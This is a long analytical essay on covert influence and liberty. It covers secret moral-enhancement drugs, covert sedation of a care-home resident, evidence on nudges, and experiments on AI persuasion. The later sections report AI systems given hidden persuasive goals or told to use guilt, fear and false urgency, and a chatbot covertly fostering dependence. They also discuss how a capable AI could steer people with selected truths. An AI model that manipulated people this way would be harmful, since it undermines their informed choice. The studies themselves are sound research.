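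Zambrano says that if an evil genius secretly gave people immoral desires, those desires wouldn't be their own. Crutchfield accepts that they would be as authentic as any others, since all our desires have outside causes. He sees no deeper difference between the evil genius's influence and a display of watermelons at the front of a shop that makes us want watermelon. Austin-Eames objects that on this view a brainwashed person's beliefs are authentic as long as she accepts them as her own.

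Crutchfield is right that an outside cause alone can't make a desire inauthentic, but that doesn't mean all outside causes are alike. A shopper who notices that she wants a watermelon can remember that she has one at home and walk on. If the drug works as well as Crutchfield assumes, second thoughts may not overcome its effect so easily.

Austin-Eames also doubts that secrecy is worth its risks. He imagines the British government disguising Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Only 3% of people in the UK refused vaccination in the summer of 2021, so the disguise would have added little protection, and its discovery could have been disastrous for trust. In the case of enhancement, we don't know how many people would refuse an open programme, or how much their refusal would raise the risk of ultimate harm. He adds that many people might be glad to know about the programme, since they would like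 to be better friends and parents and to live with less crime. He claims only that Crutchfield hasn't shown a secret programme to be better overall, not that an open one is.

This criticism of the argument from utility is fair, but it would be much weaker if refusing were common and extremely dangerous. The question about liberty doesn't depend on how common or dangerous refusing is.

### What happened to the people who would have refused?

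According to Austin-Eames, Crutchfield claims in a 2021 book that an intrusion on a person's liberty is greater if she knows about it. Austin-Eames answers that whether her liberty has been intruded on is "orthogonal" to whether she knows. Her ignorance doesn't remove any obstacles or give her more control, so it only makes her think she has more liberty than she does. He seems right. Knowing may well make her unhappier, but Crutchfield has already counted her unhappiness under utility.

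The 2019 argument instead needs the premise that punishing people for refusing restricts their liberty, but taking away their chance to refuse doesn't restrict it any further.

Suppose a council has a drug that makes people care more about their neighbours' lungs, and wants all 1,000 people who burn plastic to take it. In an open programme with a £200 fine for refusing, 850 take the drug and 150 refuse and pay the fine. In a secret programme, the council puts the drug in the tap water, so all 1,000 take it and nobody pays a fine. Crutchfield would count the 150 fines against the open programme and conclude that the secret one restricts liberty less.

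But the 150 people who would have paid £200 to keep their own motives in the open programme have no way to keep them in the secret one. Measured by the options it removes, the secret programme restricts them more.

Crutchfield's argument from utility relies on the people who would have refused the drug, since the secret programme works better because it reaches them. His argument from liberty leaves them out by comparing two people who have both taken the drug. The drug restricts those two people equally, but the secret programme gives it to 150 more people, all of whom would have paid to avoid it.

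The secret programme does spare the 850 who would have taken the drug anyway from facing a threat. If the penalty under the open programme were life imprisonment instead of £200, the option to refuse would be worth very little. In the extreme case, officials would hold people down and inject them, so the open programme would also leave no way to refuse, and people would suffer violence as well. Crutchfield's comparison is much stronger in that case, which is also the one that most resembles medicine.

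### Hidden sedatives

In October 2014, a council's memory team became concerned about a 92-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, whom the courts call AG. CASCAIDr's *AG (by her litigation friend the Official Solicitor) v BMBC & SNH* (2017) describes her living in squalor without food. After a fall she went to hospital, where she refused respite care. Professionals assessed her as lacking the capacity to decide about her care, and she was moved to a care home on the grounds that this was in her best interests.

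An English care home needed official authorisation to confine AG, a resident, and she challenged that authorisation in the Court of Protection, which deals with people who lack capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty* reports that during the case it emerged that the home was secretly giving her strong sedatives, first promethazine and then diazepam. Her care plan contained no conditions about them. According to Mills & Reeve's *Court provides guidance on covert medication* (2021), the judge found that nobody had properly considered the secrecy or applied the expected reviews and safeguards.

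The judge's 2016 guidance doesn't treat hidden medication as a gentle alternative to force. *The secret life of medication* (2016), a summary by the law firm Bevan Brittan, calls it a clear infringement of the right to a private life, though sometimes a necessary one, and reports that medication always calls for close scrutiny if staff give it covertly or without consent. *DOLS case law summary 2016 18* (Mughal and Richards, 2018) tells assessors to record hidden medication as a restriction, and to consider attaching conditions and authorising the confinement for a shorter time. *Deprivation of liberty* (2016), a set of training slides, lists treatment "against their will or without knowledge" as a single sign that someone may have lost their liberty.

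English law also supports Harris's view of the locked room. In a 2014 case, the Supreme Court held that people are deprived of their liberty if they are under complete supervision and control and aren't free to leave. According to the training slides, it makes no difference whether they object or how pleasant the place is, because "a gilded cage is still a cage". So a home can deprive a resident of her liberty even if she never tries the front door.

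Hidden medication can still be less restrictive than force, depending on the patient. Suppose a confused man needs a week of antibiotics and fights anyone who offers him a tablet. Crushing the tablets into his yoghurt will probably frighten and hurt him less than having two nurses hold him down for injections. It seems reasonable to call hiding the tablets less restrictive, because he couldn't have avoided the injections anyway.

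A daily sedative is different because it may also change how a resident reacts to everything else. AG was contesting her confinement, and if the drugs made her too drowsy to complain, staff and judges might have concluded she had settled in. Openly holding her arm for an injection would at least have left her able to protest afterwards.

The safeguards compensate for the fact that a patient can't object to something she doesn't know about. Doughty Street Chambers' *Essential safeguards for use of covert medication* and another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, set out what the guidance requires:

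- Staff must fully consult healthcare professionals and the patient's family.
- The assessments and the authorisation must clearly state that staff are hiding medication.
- If the authorisation lasts more than six months, it should provide for reviews, possibly monthly.
- The patient's representative must be fully involved, and can apply for a review.
- The home must report any change in the drug, its strength or its dose, and each change should trigger a review.

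The medication is therefore secret only from the patient. Her daughter, her doctor and the official who authorised her confinement should all know about it, and any of them can object. Crutchfield's programme would meet almost none of these requirements, because it keeps the drug out of medical records and hides it from families and nearly all doctors.

AG also lacked the capacity to decide about her care, whereas most of the 1,000 householders are capable of deciding whether to burn plastic. In England, an adult with capacity can generally refuse medical treatment, even for foolish reasons. The yoghurt may be milder than the injection for the confused man, but the council would have to justify using either on a householder with capacity.

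### From drugs to arguments

In all three cases, an influence that nobody notices can still restrict people, because failing to notice it doesn't restore the options they have lost. Sometimes it is milder than force, but that is because it spares them pain or fear, or because they already had no way to refuse.

Persuasion needn't work like this. If an AI openly tells a householder that plastic fumes are dangerous, she knows the conversation is happening and can end it, so she has the chance to refuse that Austin-Eames wanted to protect. She can also ask for evidence, and if she later reads that the AI was wrong, she can change her mind. A belief about fumes will often give way to better information, but Crutchfield's grey squares keep looking different however much we know about them, and a sedative doesn't wear off any faster because a patient has found a flaw in the case for it.

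Persuasion can even do what Persson and Savulescu want from moral enhancement. A householder who hears about the asthmatic boy next door may feel more sympathy for him, with good reason. If the AI invented the boy, it has misled her, but she can find this out by talking to her neighbours.

These advantages depend on how the AI persuades people. If it has also spent six months secretly making a householder more anxious for approval, she can't refuse that, just as she couldn't refuse a drug in the tap water. Unlike AG, she has no representative who must be told about it.

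A persuader can also be so effective that the ability to ask for evidence makes no difference. The AI described earlier got 970 of the 1,000 people to stop burning plastic even when the fumes were harmless. If the fumes are in fact dangerous, most of the people it talks to are like the man who wants to stay in the locked room. They stop for reasons they accept, and never find out that they would have stopped just as readily for bad ones. The 40 farmers are like someone in the same room who has good reason to leave. If the AI talks them out of leaving, they won't find out that the door was locked either.

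## How strongly do nudges and AI persuasion move people today?

The earlier figures for the AI, the default and the ban were imaginary, including the 970 of 1,000 people the AI talked out of burning harmless plastic. Researchers have measured much smaller effects from real nudges and AI systems. They have rarely checked whether the people who hold out are the ones with good reason to, like the 40 farmers, but that matters as much for resistibility as the size of the effect.

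### Nudges before and after correction

The most comprehensive meta-analysis of nudging appeared in 2022. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies and found an average Cohen's *d* of 0.43 (recounted in Dung 2025, *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*). Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged group and the other group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people ordinarily differ. An effect of 0.43 is large for an intervention as simple as rearranging a shelf; on an IQ scale, it would be about six and a half points.

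Journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Suppose twenty canteens move their fruit to eye level and it makes no difference. Fruit sales will still rise in one or two of them by chance, and if only those canteens publish their results, anyone who pools the published studies will conclude that moving the fruit increases sales.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method estimates how much more likely a study is to be published if it finds an effect, and adjusts for the tendency of small, imprecise studies to report the largest effects. They ran it on all the results, then on only the most precise result from each study.

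| Kind of nudge | Published average (*d*) | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues concluded that no evidence remains that nudges work. That is about right for information nudges, where the data favoured "no average effect" over "some effect" by about 34 to 1, or 11 to 1 with the most precise results. But it is too strong for nudging as a whole. The full data fitted both possibilities about equally well, and the most precise results favoured an effect by about 3 to 1, which is weak evidence that nudges work.

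Averages are also a poor guide to any particular nudge. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They pointed out that even under a severe correction by Mertens and colleagues, the effects of individual studies ranged about one standard deviation either side of the average, though publication bias may have caused some of that spread. They name defaults as one of the few nudges that can reasonably be expected to have large and consistent effects. According to Dung, Mertens and colleagues didn't dispute the substance of these criticisms.

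### What happened when governments tried it

A better way to address publication bias is to study trials whose results could not go unreported. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared trials in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which are teams that test nudges for government. The average nudge raised take-up, the share of people who do what the nudge encourages, by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

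DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between academic and nudge unit results to selective publication, which small samples make worse. The average academic trial had 484 participants and the average nudge unit trial about 10,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. The comparison depends on the units' records being complete. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* notes that DellaVigna and Linos had access to the comprehensive record and so assumed the units did not report selectively, and that they also checked the results for the usual signs of bias.

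An average nudge by the council would stop about 14 of the 1,000 people from burning plastic. Based on the studies in journals, the council would have expected 87. A default might stop many more than 14, and a leaflet probably fewer. Nudges that change how easy something is to do seem to work better than nudges that give people information. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* describes a meta-analysis on healthy eating in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels.

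Later work hasn't restored the early optimism about nudges. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes inconsistent findings across trials and growing doubt about whether nudges can change much. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers messages about how other people behave, found too many positive results among its least precise studies. That finding is relevant to any council that plans to tell householders their neighbours have stopped.

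### Who resists a nudge?

If an influence moves 14 people in 1,000, the other 986 may not have noticed it, rather than considered it and turned it down. So the small effect doesn't show that the influence is easy to resist.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* reviews research on nudges and reports that people's susceptibility depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they are deciding automatically or deliberately. If that holds generally, a default mostly moves households that were half inclined to stop, while the farms opt out, which is how a mild measure should work.

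Dung mostly disagrees that the weakness of nudges counts in their favour. Defenders say nudges should be easy to resist, so a weaker nudge might be less objectionable. Dung replies that a less effective nudge has smaller benefits, while many of the objections to it remain just as strong. For example, a hidden nudge that moves 14 people is just as hidden as one that moves 400. He makes an exception for nudges that fail mainly with people they would have made worse off, where he thinks weakness is plausibly an advantage.

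Dung is right about secrecy, but he is asking whether nudging is permissible, all things considered. On the narrower question of how much a measure restricts people, being easy to ignore counts in its favour, even if that also makes the measure useless.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data, so they couldn't drop a failed experiment unnoticed.

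In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't say whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so comparing results with this group's removes any change that comes merely from chatting and answering the question twice. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants could leave after the second exchange.

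| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, after a typical career of 10,000 conversations | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 points |
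| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | Instructions to persuade by providing information | About 13 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI beat debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 4.6 points. Four of the debaters were world champions, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. The researchers then gave the returning debaters a tool that showed them the AI's instructions, how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they improved by only about one point, which could easily have been chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

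The difference is larger among people who initially opposed the position. The AI persuaded 48% of them to support it, while the various groups of humans persuaded 24–34%. This meets the definition of superhuman persuasion used here, at least for persuading strangers by text.

This persuasion is also far from irresistible, because 52% of the people who started out opposed were not won over. If all 1,000 householders opposed giving up garden fires and responded as these participants did, about 480 would end the conversation in favour of stopping, and some of those would presumably still burn plastic.

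People sometimes act on what an AI tells them. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and others with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

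That makes the AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is much more certain. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI, so part of its lead came from larger gifts. It is also easier to give away money you received a few minutes ago than to change how you handle your rubbish every week.

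### Why the AI won

The coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over them disappeared. It also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The average number of claims each group made accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the human and AI groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Participants who talked to the slower AI also rated its arguments as much weaker and felt they had learned much less, while their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much. The AI's advantage therefore doesn't seem to have come from making people feel understood.

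The experiments don't show why people are more persuaded when they are given more claims. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Either would be persuasion by reasons, which would support the usual ranking of persuasion as less restrictive than coercion. But listeners might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves.

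The evidence on accuracy supports the less flattering explanation. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants hardly noticed the inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that it had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

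A persuader who gives people reasons should do worse when the reasons are bad. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this directly. They never assigned some AIs to argue honestly and others to make things up, and persuaders that make more errors may differ in other ways too. But they cite separate studies in which AI systems persuaded people both to give up conspiracy theories and to adopt them. A householder has more time to look things up than someone in a 14-minute paid chat, but if she doesn't use that time, she may be only slightly better protected against a false case for stopping than against a true one.

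### When the AI hides its aim or plays on guilt

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examines less honest methods. The researchers, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two made-up health supplements.

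About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. Another third chatted with an AI that had a covert goal of moving them to one side but was instructed not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest chatted with an AI that had the same kind of goal and was explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as creating false urgency or appealing to guilt and fear. The table shows the share of people who started on the opposite side and crossed over, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

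| Topic | One-sided cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI was much more effective than the cards on investments and more effective on policy. On supplements, it was more effective only when it was told to manipulate. The cards were unusually persuasive there, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from a focus group, and participants found the AI repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two. A council may therefore learn little about persuading people on garden fires from a figure for one subject or one country.

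Changing what people did was harder. About 60% of those who talked to either AI about investments put some of a real bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. More people signed up to a petition after talking to an AI about policy. The AI had no clear effect on political donations, or on either of the actions measured in the health study.

Manipulative tactics seem to have added little. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the replies from the AI told to manipulate contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other AI, yet the two did about equally well on most measures. Participants who heard appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to change their minds, while those who heard attacks on a group of people or doubts about the information around them were more likely to.

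These are only correlations, and an AI may well resort to guilt after a listener has already started resisting. The researchers used another AI to count the tactics, and it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult examples. Even so, the result is mildly encouraging, since an AI that wanted to stop garden fires would probably lose little persuasive power by not mentioning the disappointed old man next door. But both AIs concealed their goals, so both were manipulative if manipulation is hidden influence. The experiment mostly compares two degrees of manipulation, rather than manipulation with honest argument.

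In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied people who weren't expecting an argument. They had 1,035 people ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be benign or harmful, such as making people depend on it.

The median change in belief was close to zero, but people moved an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale in one direction or the other. Some of that is surely noise, since few people would put a slider in the same place twice, but a median near zero can still hide many large changes. Shen and colleagues also tried four published methods for rating persuasion or detecting manipulative language. The best score had a correlation of only 0.14 with how far people moved, so counting manipulative phrases in a transcript isn't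 a good way to measure how much an AI influenced someone.

### Does it help to know the listener?

Evidence is mixed on whether an AI is more persuasive when it knows people's weaknesses, which is what many people worry about most. Akbulut and colleagues contrast two studies. In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, messages that an AI had fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. A large 2025 study by Hackenburg and others found only small effects from personalisation and much larger ones from factual detail. The two studies personalised messages in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement.

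The AI systems that beat the debaters had instructions to provide information. Personalisation might add to their influence, but an AI doesn't seem to need someone's medical records to persuade better than a world champion debater. This makes reading those records harder to justify. It also means a council couldn't make an AI's influence weak simply by withholding personal data.

### How long the effect lasts

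In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results.

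The remaining 1.9-point effect is small, but it suggests that participants weren't only saying what the researchers wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for months. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so this suggests that the AI didn't just overwhelm people with text before they could think of objections.

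One conversation with an AI looks very mild compared with a ban, because its effect fades. If a council bans garden fires in March, the ban still applies in December, but most of the effect of a persuasive conversation in March would have worn off by then. To make the change last, the council would have to have the AI talk to residents again, perhaps every month. People already talk to chatbots far more often than that, and nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations only restore the effect or increase it.

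### Could people refuse if they had reason to?

The 13-point figure for AI and the 1.4-point figure for nudges aren't directly comparable. Nudge units count the people who do something, while most of the AI experiments measured how far opinions shifted on a scale. An average shift of 13 points could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot, and it doesn't mean that 13% of people changed what they did.

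The participants in the AI studies were also paid volunteers who had agreed to have the conversation, whereas most people would not give a stranger 14 minutes of their attention. On the other hand, the AI had only one short text chat with people who had no relationship with it. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year might be easier to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that a persuader whom people already know and trust may do better than the strangers they tested.

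Within these limits, most people could still resist the best AI persuaders. They could end the conversation, over half of those who began opposed were not persuaded, and most of the effect faded on its own. But whether people would have refused when they had good reason to is a better test of resistibility than how many hold out, and the findings about accuracy are much less reassuring on that test. A listener who finds false claims as convincing as true ones may still hold out, but not because she has spotted what is wrong with the argument.

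No one has yet run that test on ordinary practical choices by giving the same AI good and bad cases to argue, so the best available clues are about which people the AI does best with. Its lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The lead was 8.7 points among those who began less favourable to the position and 3.7 among those who began more favourable, though people who already agree have less room to move.

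The 40 farmers have one protection against AI persuasion that the participants lacked, even though they would be among the less favourable, whom the AI might seem most able to persuade. Someone who changes her mind about national policy in a paid survey doesn't have to act on it, whereas a farmer who agrees to stop burning plastic still has plastic piled in the yard and no lorry coming to collect it.

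## Does persuasion stay gentle when the persuader is far more capable?

The plastic piled in the farmer's yard gives him a practical reason to go back on his agreement. A better persuader would anticipate that and might find him a recycling firm, in which case he has lost nothing, or might keep talking until he resigns himself to the pile.

Today's AI systems already out-argue elite debaters by text, although about half of the people who start out opposed stay opposed. Later systems may leave far fewer. The argument that their influence would no longer count as mild has three steps:

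1. Information, nudges and persuasion rank as milder than bans partly because people can easily resist them.
2. As a persuader becomes more capable, people find it harder to resist, even though every option stays open.
3. So beyond some level of capability, persuasion loses part of the justification for its low rank.

### Testing the steps

Someone who measures restriction only by options will reject the argument. A conversation removes no options however well it works, so on this view persuasion's low rank never depended on anyone resisting. But leaflets and defaults seemed gentle because a mistaken one does little damage and because people in unusual situations can carry on as before. Both advantages disappear if everyone goes along, whatever options they still have on paper. Persuasion's low rank depends only partly on resistance, though, because a conversation involves no fine or criminal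 record, however capable the persuader is.

Greater capability doesn't always make it harder for people to refuse when they have good reason to, which is the kind of resistance that matters here. If a doctor learns to explain blood results more clearly, more of her patients will give up drinking, but those with healthy livers will be no easier to persuade than before. So the argument that persuasion becomes less gentle as the persuader becomes more capable depends on a kind of ability that works about as well for bad conclusions as for good ones.

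Persuasion can lose part of its justification and still be milder than a ban. This loss is unlikely to happen at a sharp point.

More capable AI would also make bans easier to enforce. A council could detect every garden fire and send out the fine within the hour, so the fair comparison for a future persuader is with a ban that people can rarely get away with breaking. But even a perfectly enforced £200 fine lets a farmer carry on if stopping would cost him £400, whereas a perfect persuader would decide whether he carries on.

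### How ability makes influence harder to resist

In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Yeung (2017) compares a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. Both leave the driver free, since she can take the hump fast if she doesn't mind the jolt, and she can ignore a suggested turn. But the hump is the same for everybody, so it also slows ambulances, while Google Maps responds to the individual driver. When she misses a turn, it works out a new route from her position and the live traffic.

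Yeung uses the word "hypernudge" for nudges that software keeps adjusting in this way. The software changes what a person sees in response to what they do and to trends across the whole population. It also sends data about them back to the designer, who can reuse it elsewhere. Yeung calls this power soft but extraordinarily strong. She finds it more troubling than speed humps because a hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a single hypernudge by Facebook can affect millions of people.

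Her account of the mechanism seems more secure than her claim about its strength, because the measured effects of ordinary nudges have turned out to be small. Google Maps also makes the technique look more benign, because the driver chose the destination. An AI that meets a householder's every refusal with a new approach is steering her towards a goal the council chose. She can end the matter by throwing away a leaflet, but refusing the AI gives it information it can use in its next attempt.

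The same flexibility could help the 40 remote farms. An AI using hypernudges could identify a farm that no lorry reaches and leave it alone, which would be an improvement on a ban whose drafters forgot to exempt it. But the farmer would depend on the AI to find out about his situation and give it proper weight, whereas a leaflet would let him exempt himself.

Conversation allows finer adjustment than a map does. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that an AI can change its strategy in response to each reply and, over a long exchange, move someone in steps too small to notice. They define persuasion as influence that a person can "(theoretically)" resist. The word "theoretically" makes the definition broad enough to include an influence that only one person in a million resists.

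An AI that never lies could also become very hard to resist, by predicting which truths will persuade each person. Suppose there are 50 true things to say against garden fires, such as that the smoke makes next door's washing smell. Each has a 5% chance of getting a given householder to stop, independently of the others. A volunteer who picks one at random for each household gets about 50 of the 1,000 to stop. An AI that could predict every reaction would fail only with householders whom none of the 50 would persuade. The chance of that is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the AI would get about 920 people to stop by telling each of them one true thing.

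These figures are invented, and people who ignore one remark about smoke will often ignore the next, which would lower the total. Current systems also seem far from such foresight, since studies of personalised messages have found mixed results. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether stopping is a good idea. If there are also 50 true things to say in favour of bonfires, the same AI could get 920 people to light one.

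An AI can also be more patient than a canvasser, who has other doors to knock on. It can come back every week, remember each objection and wait for a day when the householder is tired. The effect of one conversation mostly fades within months, but that gives her little protection if the AI is there when she can do something hard to reverse, such as selling her incinerator.

When one persuader reaches everyone, its mistakes can be harder to notice. Suppose 100 volunteers each read up on the fumes and then visit ten households, and each volunteer has a 20% chance of misunderstanding the research. On average 200 households get bad advice, but many of their neighbours get good advice, and sooner or later two neighbours will compare what they were told. Now suppose one AI, with only a 10% chance of misunderstanding the research, talks to all 1,000 households. On average it misleads half as many,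 but if it does misunderstand the research, it misleads all of them, and no neighbour has heard anything different that could reveal the mistake.

*Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, raises a related worry about speed. Opinions usually spread from person to person. A system that talks to millions of people directly could change mass opinion much faster, and political institutions may be unprepared. In the council's case, the councillors who ought to call a halt may have been listening to the AI too.

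### How much can a truthful persuader achieve?

A sufficiently rational listener can be persuaded only up to a mathematical limit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, guilty or innocent. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but he must report the results in full, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

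If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with a deliberately blurred investigation, which always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in every seven innocent people. Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows:

| | Evidence points to guilt, judge convicts | Evidence points to innocence, judge acquits |
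|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| All 100 | 60 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the defendant is guilty in 30 cases out of 60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. She is right in 70 cases, counting the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has told no lies and has gained twice as many convictions as the whole truth would have given him. The judge is no more accurate than before, and the 30 innocent people she convicts are much worse off.

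He can't get more than 60. Let *p* be the probability of guilt before any evidence, *t* the threshold at which the judge convicts, and *q* the share of defendants she convicts. A rational judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to *p*, because evidence that can raise her suspicion in some cases must lower it in others. Her belief is at least *t* whenever she convicts, and it can't be below zero when she acquits. Therefore

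*p* ≥ *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × 0, and so *q* ≤ *p* / *t*.

The limit is *p*/*t* whenever *p* is below *t*, however clever the persuader is. Suppose a householder thinks there is a 30% chance that the fumes from burning plastic are dangerous, and would stop burning it at 50%. By her own starting beliefs, nobody has more than a 60% chance of getting her to stop, because 0.3 divided by 0.5 is 0.6. A farmer who also starts at 30% but has more to lose might need to be 90% sure, and then the limit is one in three. The people with the strongest reasons to carry on are the hardest to persuade, as they should be under a mild measure.

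All this depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor chose his evidence. If she mistakes his investigation for an ordinary reliable one, he can design it to point to guilt every time, report each result truthfully and get 100 convictions out of 100. She would be right in only 30 cases, far fewer than if she had ignored him. Most householders are more like this mistaken judge. They hear about the three studies the AI mentions but don't know about the 40 it left out, or why it left them out.

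The limit also assumes that both sides start from the same probability. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* drops this assumption. In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work harder. If they share the same starting beliefs, no experiment she commissions can raise his effort on average, but if they disagree, one might. In the courtroom, if 60% of defendants are guilty but the judge thinks only 30% are, the blurred investigation leads to about 77 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60. That is more than the limit calculated from the judge's own beliefs, so the limit may not protect a householder whose starting beliefs are wrong.

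Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion are probably not fully rational. A much more capable persuader would presumably be better at finding the ways in which they are irrational.

### The case for thinking that persuasion stays mild

Kamenica and Gentzkow also divide the ways of getting someone to act into incentives, which change what a person gains by acting, and persuasion, which changes what she believes. They count both payments and coercion as incentives. On this division, persuasion does not become coercion, however skilled the persuader is.

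A defender of the usual ranking can add that a more capable persuader may simply have better reasons. An AI that has read every study on fumes should convince more people than a volunteer who has read one, and the additional people stop because they know more. Gaining a correct belief does not reduce a person's agency. A driver who turns back because someone tells her the bridge is down has more control over her journey than she had before. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Jürgen Habermas's ideal of deliberation, in which "no force except that of the better argument" counts.

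This seems right for reasons that fit the listener's circumstances. But El-Sayed and colleagues point out that good reasons can lead to harm when someone lacks an important fact. Their example is a person who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and can't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The AI's case about fumes could also be excellent and still leave out the fact that the lorry never comes. A farmer who knows this can supply the missing fact himself, unless the AI has convinced him that it doesn't matter.

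Another defence is that words have limited power over people. People on internet forums about AI now debate this in terms of "superpersuasion", which comes in degrees. An AI might be as persuasive as a car salesman, or as the most charismatic leaders in history. It might have a leader's charisma with millions of people at once and adapt its approach to each. Beyond that, people imagine something like hypnosis, and finally an AI that could make anyone do anything.

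Sceptics think the upper end of this scale is out of reach for any intelligence that can communicate only through text. Much human persuasion depends on what the persuader can offer, and a chatbot can't by itself give its listener a job or be visibly hurt when he says no. The listener can also end the conversation by closing his laptop. A few typed sentences may reveal too little about his brain to predict his behaviour in detail. Humans have been persuading and resisting one another for so long that evolution may have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics. People also learn to guard against tricks once they have heard of them.

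Their opponents see no reason why an AI could not become more persuasive than the best human. Most people could probably name someone who can talk them into things nobody else could, and an AI might learn to be that persuasive with everyone. It could also rehearse a conversation with a simulated listener a thousand times before having the real one.

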